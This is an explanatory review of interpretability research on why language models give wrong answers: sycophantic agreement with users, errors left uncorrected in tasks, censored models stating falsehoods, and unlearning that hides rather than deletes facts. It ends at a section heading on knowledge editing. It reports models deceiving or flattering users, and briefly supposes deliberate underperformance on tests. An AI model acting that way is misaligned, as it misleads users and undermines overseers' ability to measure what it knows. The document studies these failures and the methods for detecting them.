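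The study's patching experiment can't show whether the right answer was overridden or never formed. Wang and colleagues copied the state at layer 32 from the run without an opinion into the run with one, which cut Llama's agreement by 36%. But layer 32 is the last layer, so the copied state already contained the finished answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched every layer and added a control that makes the results much easier to interpret. They compared three versions of each question. In their example, the right answer is helium and the user suggests hydrogen:

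| Version | Opinion in the prompt | Label on helium | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | D | D (right) |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | D | B (wrong) |
| Label-swapped | None | B | B (right) |

The model's answer changes from D to B in the last two versions, but only the last one contains an opinion. Chen and colleagues copied the last token's state from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back towards D.

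In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the plain run's last-token state into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on, so that is about where the model starts writing its chosen answer to the last token. Copying the state into the opinion run began to work earlier, at around layer 12. Since the plain run's state doesn't yet contain the answer D at that layer, the patch must have worked by removing the user's opinion, which had already reached the last token.

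Chen and colleagues traced the user's opinion to a group of early attention heads. Probes on the output of these heads could recover the user's answer but largely not the right one. Later heads, which normally retrieve the right answer, retrieved the user's instead. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and only slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

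The early heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, and on trivia questions with no options. These findings are good evidence of early redirection. However, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer, and for each question they used the wrong option that had the largest effect. Redirection may be less complete when the opinion is barely enough to change the answer.

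Persuasive text seems to work in much the same way. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put passages arguing for a wrong option before factual questions and tested models from four families. The passages changed which option a few attention heads in the middle layers attended to, and these heads copied whichever option they attended to. In Llama-3, the most important of these heads was in layer 17. Restoring only this head's attention pattern raised the probability of the right option by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output.

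An answer that never reaches the last token may still have formed elsewhere. In a multiple-choice question, the right option is part of the prompt, and the model could represent it as correct at that option's tokens. Sun and colleagues' probes could distinguish the right option's tokens from those of the option the passage promoted. But the probes may simply have detected which option was promoted, which would be possible even if the model didn't know the right one. The attribute lens provides better evidence, because it often still found the right fact at the subject after the prompt had stated a false one.

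Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, report instead that a late layer erases the right answer. They gave three models medical questions with wrong hints from people of varying authority, and found that the erasure was more thorough when the hint came from someone more senior. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, in which Chen and colleagues could not read the right answer at the last token better than chance until layer 16. What looks like erasure in the logit lens could therefore be the right answer failing to become readable. Joswin and colleagues also used probes, which can detect information that the lens misses, so some of the erasure may be real. In either case the model's parameters still hold the fact, and letting the models reason step by step partly restored the right answer.

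### Noticing that a claim is false

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence for redirection. Pandey looked for the attention heads whose output changed most in each of two comparisons. In the first, a user suggests either a right or a wrong answer to a trivia question. In the second, the model reads true and false statements that nobody endorses. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both comparisons, and chance would give about one. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the median overlap was 67%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and that a sycophantic model detects the user's error and agrees anyway.

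Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging factual statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore normally help the model resist false opinions.

The two findings are compatible, because detecting that a claim is false differs from retrieving the true answer. A model might detect that "Sydney" fits badly with "capital of Australia" without ever bringing "Canberra" to the last token. Pandey's heads could signal this mismatch in the same run that Chen and colleagues' early heads steer recall towards Sydney.

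Pandey's stronger conclusion, that the model knows it is wrong when it agrees, is less well supported. The silencing experiment is mostly evidence about prompts on which Gemma had resisted the user, since those are the ones where its answer changed, but the conclusion is about the 28% of prompts on which Gemma agreed before any heads were silenced. The comparison that identified the heads averaged over both groups, so the warning could be weak or absent on the prompts where the model agreed.

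Chen and colleagues also object that both of Pandey's comparisons contrast something true with something false, so we would expect them to find heads that respond to truth, even if those heads have no special role in sycophancy. The evidence that accuracy survives silencing the heads is also uneven. Qwen3-8B scored 50% before and after silencing, which is what guessing would give on a balanced true-or-false test. In models of 70 billion parameters, silencing the heads no longer had a clear effect, perhaps because other heads carry the same signal.

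Probes are a less direct check than they may seem, because different studies have trained them to detect different things. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, truth probes barely beat guessing on sycophancy. The experiments compared cases in which the model changed its answer to please the user with cases in which it held firm, so the probes had to detect that the model's own answer was insincere. Pandey's probes only had to detect that the user's claim was false, and they transferred from sycophancy to ordinary falsehoods with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three of four models. That success isn't evidence that a probe can detect insincere answers.

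### Errors that a model leaves uncorrected

A model can recognise an error and fail to act on it even when nobody is defending the error. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 300 false claims and put each in two prompts. One prompt contained only the claim. The other made the claim part of a routine job, with a task description, a required output and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments.

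| Model | False claims corrected when shown alone | Share of those left uncorrected in a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

Newer models have replaced the closed ones in this table. The rates also probably overstate how often a single request fails. Each claim came with up to ten task prompts, and the study reports how many attempts it took to trigger a failure, which suggests that one failure was enough for a claim to count as failed.

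The models could correct the false claims when shown them alone, which is good evidence that they had the relevant knowledge. There is weaker evidence that they also detected the errors while doing the task. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal vectors at the false claim were almost identical in the two settings, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the claims to which the model assigned the lowest probability in one setting were also the least probable in the other. But the same words tend to produce similar vectors and probabilities whether they are true or false. Running the same comparison on similar true claims would have been a useful control.

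The difference in attention was more informative. When the model went along with the claim, its early layers attended to the claim only about 60% as much as when it corrected it. Later layers attended to it more than twice as much, but by then the model's states had already separated into correcting and complying. This order resembles early redirection, except that the task steers the model away from checking the claim instead of towards a particular wrong answer. The model's silence is also partly a result of following instructions, and a model that translates a false sentence without comment may still have access to the truth.

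### When the right answer does form first

The clearest support for late override comes from prompts that forbid the right answer. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a forbidden word. For example, the model had to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" forbidden. Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one.

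The researchers divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: its attention heads, its MLPs and the initial input vector. They then copied components from runs with the right answer forbidden into runs with a wrong one forbidden. Copying only the 35 most important components reproduced the full effect. Many of the attention heads among them attended to the forbidden word and lowered its score.

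These heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer than when it wasn't. They must therefore have received some information about the model's upcoming output, so the right answer had at least begun to form before they suppressed it. However, the method measures only each component's direct effect on the output, so it would miss any earlier interference with recall.

*Forbidden Facts* also shows that a prompt can suppress a right answer without opposing it. Llama-2 gave "California" a probability of 96.3% when the prompt forbade the irrelevant word "floor". Changing "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California" cut this to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. The suppressing heads had attended to "California" even though the prompt didn't forbid it. Replacing the top suppressing head's output with its output from an unaffected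 run made "California" the top answer again. This prompt contains no false claim, so it is worth testing the effect of deleting phrases that seem harmless as well.

The evidence from false examples is more mixed. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed models up to 40 classification examples with consistently wrong labels, then asked for the label of a new case. Predictions read from the first layers with the logit lens were about as accurate as after correct examples. The two accuracies diverged at a critical layer, between 13 and 14 in GPT-J on nearly all datasets, and accuracy after false examples fell. Removing five late attention heads that copied the false labels closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between the two conditions.

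| GPT-J, average over 14 datasets | Correct examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Layers after 16 switched off | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Switching off the late layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points lost to the false examples, which fits the idea that late layers override the right answer. But at layer 16 the model was already 16 points worse than after correct examples, so much of the loss happened earlier. Doing the same in two other models recovered only 2.7 points (GPT2-XL) and 0.9 points (GPT-NeoX). Most of the tasks were also ones like judging sentiment, where a model that adopts the prompt's labels may just be learning the pattern it was shown.

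A challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" comes after the model has answered, so the right answer has certainly formed. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of pushback relies on different heads from a stated opinion, with only four of the ten most important early heads in common. Several of the others carried the model's original answer in the second turn, and replacing their output with their first-turn output helped to restore that answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the original answer. However, the heads may have taken it from the model's earlier reply, so we can't tell whether the model recalled the fact a second time before dropping it.

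*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that, in a Gemma-3 model, the heads most closely linked to giving in to the user attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees.

If the user objects and names an alternative, the mechanism again looks like redirection, since eight of the ten most important heads match those for an opinion stated at the start. This kind of objection is especially effective. In Yao and colleagues' tests, assistant models switched to the named option on 61 to 100% of questions they had answered correctly, and most switched from firmly held answers almost as readily as from loosely held ones.

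### Suppressed or persuaded?

These mechanisms also seem to come from different stages of training. Yao and colleagues compared assistant models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. Every base model already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when the user merely asked if they were sure, base models mostly kept their answers, while the assistants often dropped theirs, even the ones they had been most certain of.

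In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most of the susceptibility, including to hints in the prompt, to later training. Yao and colleagues suggest that the two studies measure different things, because the number of changed answers depends on how firmly a model held them as well as on how strongly the prompt pushed. Gupta and colleagues also found that hints, false examples and invented earlier replies affect different directions in a model's activations, even when they change its answers in similar ways.

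Sycophancy also isn't represented the same way in every model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes on agreement about facts and tested them on agreement about opinions, and vice versa. The probes' AUROC was 0.87 to 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 to 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B. A tester therefore can't assume that a mechanism found in one model, or for one kind of pressure, explains an error in another.

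Base models already weigh claims by their source, which suggests that some sycophancy is a misjudgement of evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes this argument using GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. The models followed a wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often than the user's. Telling the models that the user would never see their reply made little difference.

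That last test may underestimate how much the models try to please users, because Shapira and colleagues told them in both conditions that only factual correctness would count. Their experiment on model weights is stronger evidence. They zeroed 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, chosen only for their role in sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less often and otherwise performed about as well as before, but they also accepted correct information from reliable sources less often. When the researchers chose weights for their role in following reliable sources instead, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

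If the model treated the user's claim as evidence, the error still counts as suppression in the sense used here, because the right answer returns when the tester deletes the claim. But the model may have stopped favouring that answer rather than concealed it. Resistance to pressure is also not a sign of better knowledge. On a set of questions where half of the user's suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% of the suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78%. When a credible source made the same suggestions, Opus 5 still accepted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 accepted 98%.

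## Can a fact that training hid be told from one that was removed?

When a sentence in the prompt suppresses the right answer, a tester can delete that sentence and ask again. This test isn't available when training suppresses the answer, and the model may repeat the same falsehood however the question is worded. Its answers can then look exactly like those of a model that doesn't know the fact.

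These cases are easier to separate with models that some developers train to avoid the truth on certain topics and models that some researchers train to forget facts they had learned. There is good evidence that both kinds of model once held the facts, so researchers can check whether a test finds them. If the facts are invented, researchers can also train a model that never saw them and count how often the test wrongly reports that it knows them.

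### Censored models

Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two open models of this kind, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They generated 960 questions on 12 topics, kept 100 that Qwen3-32B answered especially badly, and set ten aside for tuning their methods. For the other 90, they took reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions accurately. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of GPT-4.1-mini's 20 answers to a question and another model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. For example, a good answer about how people in China remember the protests would mention candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of "Tank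 Man".

The Qwen3 models often answered with falsehoods but occasionally told the truth, which suggests they had learned at least some of the facts. Several general methods got the models to state more of them, including unusual question formats, examples of truthful answers on other subjects, and further training on honesty about unrelated topics. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the reference facts before honesty training and 73% after it. The training data did not cover the censored topics, so the model could not have learned these facts from it.

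A model can guess some of the facts. Candles, for example, are a common symbol of remembrance almost everywhere. Comparable questions about events after the model's training would show how often a less inhibited model guesses correctly. But guessing is unlikely to explain most of a 47-point rise across so many facts. The remaining 27% are harder to interpret, because the model may still be suppressing them or may never have learned everything that GPT-4.1-mini knows.

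Honesty training made the answers more truthful, but so did training on ordinary chat data and filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. These methods may simply disrupt the censorship, so the success of honesty training doesn't show that the model had been deciding to lie. The two methods that needed no access to the model's internals also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method eliminated all falsehoods.

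### Can a model recognise its own falsehoods?

A model might repeat an official account because its training text contained little else, which would be a wrong association rather than suppression. To test whether the models could recognise the falsehoods, Casademunt and colleagues showed each one its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Both models judged their answers nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did, so censorship seems to have had little effect on their judgement.

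Asking the models to confess was less reliable. Casademunt and colleagues asked, in the same conversation, whether the last answer had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The larger model detected falsehoods but also raised more false alarms. The smaller model flagged a problem more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A tester who asked only this question would have concluded that the smaller model could not distinguish its truthful answers from its untruthful ones.

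Probes gave similar results with less computation. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contained the same statement, such as one about the blue whale, but one followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes nearly matched self-judgement in the smaller model but did worse in the larger one. Their training data did not cover the censored topics, so this is further evidence that the models represent something about the falsity of their answers.

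These results probably overstate how well the methods work on a typical answer, because the comparison left out answers that were partly true. A judge could also do well by recognising the tone of an official statement without knowing the facts. Giving the judge true answers in an official tone and false ones in a neutral tone would test for this.

### Answers with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's answers with and without pressure to make a false statement. The model first gets a prompt that gives it a reason to make the false statement, then three neutral questions about the same claim. Another language model identifies the position in each reply, and a program compares the positions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark has over 1,500 examples in six categories, such as widely known facts, invented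 statistics, and drafts containing falsehoods, which the model is asked to continue.

Applied to Australia's capital, the scoring would work like this:

| Answer under pressure | Answers to the neutral questions | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Canberra each time | Lie |
| Sydney | Sydney each time | Honest but inaccurate |
| Sydney | Inconsistent | No belief |
| Avoids naming a city | Canberra each time | Evasive |

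The first row is good evidence that the prompt suppressed the right answer. The second is poor evidence of ignorance, because a neutral question removes only the pressure in the prompt. The censored Qwen3 models state falsehoods even without pressure, so if they did so consistently, MASK would count the falsehoods as beliefs and score the models as honest. Three answers are also a small sample. A model that answers "Sydney" 80% of the time will give that answer three times in a row 51% of the time, even if all its other answers are "Canberra".

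A model could also underperform on a test deliberately, in which case its wrong answers would say little about what it knows.

### What would count as removing a fact?

Unlearning is training meant to delete a fact from a model, often to protect privacy, comply with copyright or remove dangerous knowledge. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or disturb its internal states when the topic comes up. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) separate methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended only to keep it out of the output. They note growing evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge behave as if they only hide it.

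The usual standard for removal is a model trained from scratch on the same data without the unwanted facts. Ren and colleagues define success as matching that model's output probabilities. But two models can give the same answers to every question a tester tries even if only one has the fact in its parameters.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and imagine that the true year had been 1949. If unlearning really removed the year, the parameters it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases:

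I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the trained model's parameters, and U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning. The mutual information, I, measures how much information the parameters contain about the answer. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, and the definition only makes sense for facts that a model can't work out from other knowledge. In practice, researchers try to recover the fact and compare the result with what they get from a model that never learned it.

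### Bringing back some facts by teaching others

Training a model on a deleted fact and watching it return proves little, because the training could have taught the fact again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by never training on the facts they test:

1. They choose facts that don't help a model to guess one another, and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. They train the model again on four-fifths of the facts.
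3. They ask about the remaining fifth.

If unlearning left the model with a general tendency to withhold these facts, the second step may undo that tendency, and the facts that step didn't teach should return. If unlearning removed the facts, the ones not taught again should stay lost.

Deeb and Roger used the test on three unlearning methods, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and the answers to exam questions. They measured the recovery rate:

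recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% as long as unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%. The model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%, which would still mean that most of the facts had survived.

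The best check on the test uses birthdays that Deeb and Roger invented. A Llama model that had never seen any of them was given the same retraining. Its best score on the untaught birthdays, across several settings, was 31.2%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That is close to guessing, so the retraining evidently didn't give the answers away.

They also built a model that they knew still contained the birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, and it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers, which kept the birthdays in the model, and trained the second half to get some of them wrong. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the other suppressed ones to 83%, compared with 31.2% for the model that had never learned them.

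When Deeb and Roger applied ordinary unlearning to birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that never learned the birthdays would have about the same rate, since 31.2% is roughly a third of a near-perfect score. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from a short round of extra training are easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. If so, the birthdays are the facts with the best controls but also the least typical. Every copy of Llama 3 was trained on text about twentieth-century history, so nobody can say exactly how much of the recovery for real events came from better guessing.

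### When relearning misleads

Later studies differ in how well they rule out new learning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods it tested withstood retraining once the researchers had tried enough settings. They scored the models on held-out questions from WMDP, a question set about hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger had filtered this set because they found that some of its questions rely on the same information. Without such a filter, some of the apparent recovery may be new learning.

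This explanation is less plausible when the two sets of facts come from different fields. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that retraining on either the biology or the cybersecurity part of WMDP restored knowledge of the other. Training on one part is unlikely to teach a model much about the other, so the retraining probably undid a more general suppression.

Reporting the highest accuracy reached during retraining can also inflate recovery, because accuracy goes up and down and the peak is partly due to chance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which follows Deeb and Roger's procedure, reduces this effect by averaging accuracy over several rounds of training before taking the maximum. A model that never learned the facts should be retrained and scored the same way, so that it has the same chance of a lucky peak.

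Failing to recover the facts is weaker evidence than recovering them. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could hide each fact in a different place, so that recovering some would not help recover the rest. The unlearning may also have broken the model, which a tester could easily mistake for successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that retraining raised accuracy by 27 and 30 percentage points for two methods that had left general behaviour largely intact, but models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little.

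The format of the retraining questions also matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama-2 model forget ten of the 200 invented authors in a benchmark called TOFU. Retraining the model on other facts about those ten, such as their birthplaces, brought back few of their full names and sometimes none. Retraining it on full-name questions about different authors brought back the forgotten names much better. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name, such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", so lucky guesses are very unlikely to explain the result.

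Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase that introduced each name more strongly than the name itself. Questions in the same format restored the phrase, and the name came back with it. When they reworded the questions before unlearning so that no single phrase dominated, the names became much harder to recover. The names may have been removed more thoroughly or only hidden better, and the relearning test alone can't show which.

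They also re-examined an experiment on a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. Retraining on meaningless filler text brought back about as much as retraining on text about Harry Potter. Filler can't teach the plot of a novel, which suggests the model still held some of that knowledge. But recovery was measured by word overlap with the original model's answers, so part of it may have been a return of general fluency.

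### Networks small enough to read

Two-layer networks make it easier to see why unrelated training can revive a fact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to detect whether their inputs satisfied any of several logical rules, such as that four particular inputs were all true. The researchers could see each rule in the weights, and they used three methods to erase one rule. Gradient ascent reversed the training on that rule. The task-vector method calculated how the weights would change if the network learned the rule more strongly, then subtracted that change. In distillation, a new network learned from the old one using only examples of the other rules.

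| Method | Distance of the rule's weights from the original (0 = same direction, 1 = unrelated) | Runs in which training on other rules revived it | Median training rounds to relearn it from its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 7 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% | 10 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | 17 |

The first two methods barely changed the weights that detected the rule. Training on other rules then moved the weights almost straight back towards their original values, which random drift would be very unlikely to do.

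Distillation comes close to the ideal control, because the new network never saw examples of the erased rule. When later trained on such examples, it could still learn the rule, but more slowly. So if a language model gives a fact correctly after a tester retrains it on that fact, this doesn't show that the fact was hidden unless the tester knows how quickly a model without the fact would learn it. These networks are far simpler than language models, and nobody can yet read a fact from a language model's weights in the same way.

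### What remains in the hidden states?

Instead of retraining the model, a tester can look for the deleted fact in its activations. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a fact can remain there without affecting the output at all. Suppose that for some direction v, the output step's matrix W gives every token the same value:

W · v = (λ, λ, ..., λ)

Moving the final vector along v then adds the same amount to every logit, so the softmax probabilities do not change. Information stored in this direction would not show in the model's answers, but a different output step could read it.

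Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore trained a new output step for each layer on 80% of the deleted questions and answers, and tested it on the other 20%. One test question was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three versions of a Llama-2 model, each put through a different unlearning method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. For all three, the new output step at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005.

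This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had never read the article could infer the year of the party from the couple's civil partnership in December 2005. For a model of this size, the new output step also has about 131 million adjustable numbers, enough to learn a good deal about how to answer such questions. The study reports no results for a model that never read the articles, so it doesn't show how much of the recovered information had survived unlearning.

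Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained models to defeat these output steps. On news articles, retraining then brought back less of the information than it did with other methods, but on the invented authors, the score after retraining was 20.4, the same as for one of the standard methods. A model may still contain information that one kind of decoder can no longer recover.

### Comparing states with a model that never learned the fact

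Activation patching can build the missing control into the test. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use three versions of a model: a full model that learned the facts, a control that never did, and an unlearned version of the full model. They copy a state from the control into the full model and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They then do the same with a state from the unlearned model. At each layer,

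share erased = fall with the unlearned model's state / fall with the control's state

The share is 0 if the unlearned model's state does no damage, and 1 if it does as much damage as the control's, since it then carries no more of the fact than the control does. Lee and colleagues leave out layers where even the control's state makes almost no difference, because the full model can supply the answer there by itself. They average the rest, giving more weight to layers where the control's state does more damage.

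In one example, the right answer was "historical fiction", and the unlearned model had learned to say it didn't know. At layer 13, the control's state lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's state lowered it by 0.299, so unlearning had erased only 23% of the information. The score over all layers was 0.209. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which would suggest most of the fact was gone. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the lens couldn't read it, but the full model's later layers still could.

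Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 models that had learned a set of TOFU facts and 30 that had not. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit-lens score. Each model's score was averaged over hundreds of questions, so the method would probably be less accurate for a single fact. Scores can also vary widely within a model. One model's score was 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on questions about names, books and biographical details.

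Most of these tests used a model with one billion parameters. The score is capped at 1, so it can't distinguish a model that lost the fact from one so damaged that its states disrupt any answer. The test also needs a control model that never learned the fact. Without one, patching can still rank unlearning methods in almost the same order, but nobody knows which score would correspond to full removal.

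### A test that the control failed

Restoring features from the original model is riskier, because that model can still produce the answer and its features may supply it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested this on image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that normally indicate a bird. They then moved those features in the unlearned model towards and past their values in the original, by ten times the difference between the two. If the classifier recognised birds again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

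Most of the 12 methods they tested failed by this standard, including retraining without any bird pictures. The retrained classifier never labelled a bird correctly by itself, but after the restoration it was right 96 to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the layer. Jang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's earlier training on a much larger set of pictures, which had left it with general features for birds.

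This may be true, but then the retrained classifier was not a clean control. The restored features could also have supplied the answer themselves, as patching from a model that knows a fact can. In either case, the test can't show that a classifier learned about birds from the data it was meant to forget.

### How often do the tests get it wrong?

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured error rates directly. They taught invented facts to small open models and trained matching controls on the same material without those facts, giving 45 combinations of model and training run. They first examined a common test of unlearning, which checks whether a model's output matches the control's on the wordings used in training. Models that passed this test still assigned the deleted facts far too high a probability in new wordings. The gap averaged 2.82 nats, equivalent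 to a probability about 17 times as high as the control's.

Their own test therefore uses new wordings. It compares the probability the model gives each deleted fact with the probability it gave before learning any of the invented facts, then does the same for similar invented facts it was never taught. If the deleted facts have consistently gained more probability, or lost less, than the untaught ones, the test counts the model as still holding some of them.

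This comparison needs enough untaught facts. With four deleted and four untaught facts, there are 70 ways to choose which four rank highest, so even a perfect separation has a 1 in 70 chance of occurring by luck. Yang and Yeung were testing up to 20 unlearned models at once, so they needed a result with at most a 1 in 400 chance of occurring by luck, which was impossible with so few facts. With 16 untaught facts, the chance of a perfect separation by luck falls to 1 in 4,845, which is low enough. Adding untaught facts takes little work because the tester only has to measure their probabilities.

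The test flagged the models that still held the facts in all 45 cases and the controls in only one. It was less reliable when Yang and Yeung deliberately suppressed the facts. When names in the question triggered the suppression, the test caught it in 35 of 45 cases. A flag is therefore about 35 times as likely for this kind of hidden fact as for one the model never learned, though that ratio depends on a single false alarm. A pass, meaning no flag, is only 4.4 times as likely for the control as for the model with hidden facts. If the facts were initially as likely to be present as absent, a flag would raise the probability that they remain to about 97%, while a pass would lower it only to about 19%.

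A cruder form of suppression did even better. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the logits of the right answers, which divides the odds of those answers by about 22,000. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed every test based on its outputs. Because this suppression affects only the last step, a test of earlier layers should have a better chance of finding the facts.

Even the control is an imperfect standard. Yang and Yeung tried a stricter certificate with fixed limits on how far a model could differ from the expected results, and the controls met it in only one of 45 cases. Retraining the same control gave somewhat different probabilities for the same facts. Only 28% of the unlearned models that passed the familiarity test came within this variation of a model that had never learned the facts.

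The familiarity test needs more controls when it is applied to a single fact. Among 16 untaught facts, one deleted fact would rank first by luck 1 time in 17, which is above the usual 5% limit. The tester would need at least 19 untaught facts of the same kind, and the deleted fact would have to look more familiar than all of them.

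## Does editing a fact show where it was stored?

Knowledge editing tries to replace a fact in a model, whereas unlearning tries to delete one. Editing changes a small part of the parameters to make the model give a new answer while otherwise behaving as before. Developers can use it to correct an error without retraining. It might also help a tester diagnose an error by locating the fact, revealing that somebody planted the false answer, or showing whether the right answer returns once the planted one is removed.

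### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues developed the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alongside causal tracing. ROME changes one matrix, W, in one MLP. The MLP turns its input into a long list of activations, k, then multiplies k by W to produce its output, v. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of facts, in which the key k identifies the subject and the value v holds the information retrieved about it.

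Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. The editor runs the model on "Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random texts and averages the activations at the last token of the name. This gives the key, k*.
2. The editor searches for an output vector, v*, that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty keeps the continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was before.
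3. The editor changes W so that the key k* now produces v*.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes how the activations usually vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*. For another subject with key k′, the output changes by Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′. This change is small if the two keys have little in common, so the edited model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

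Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to edit false statements into GPT-2 XL. The false answer became more probable than the true one in nearly all of 7,500 cases, and for 96% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once.

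### Edits work almost anywhere

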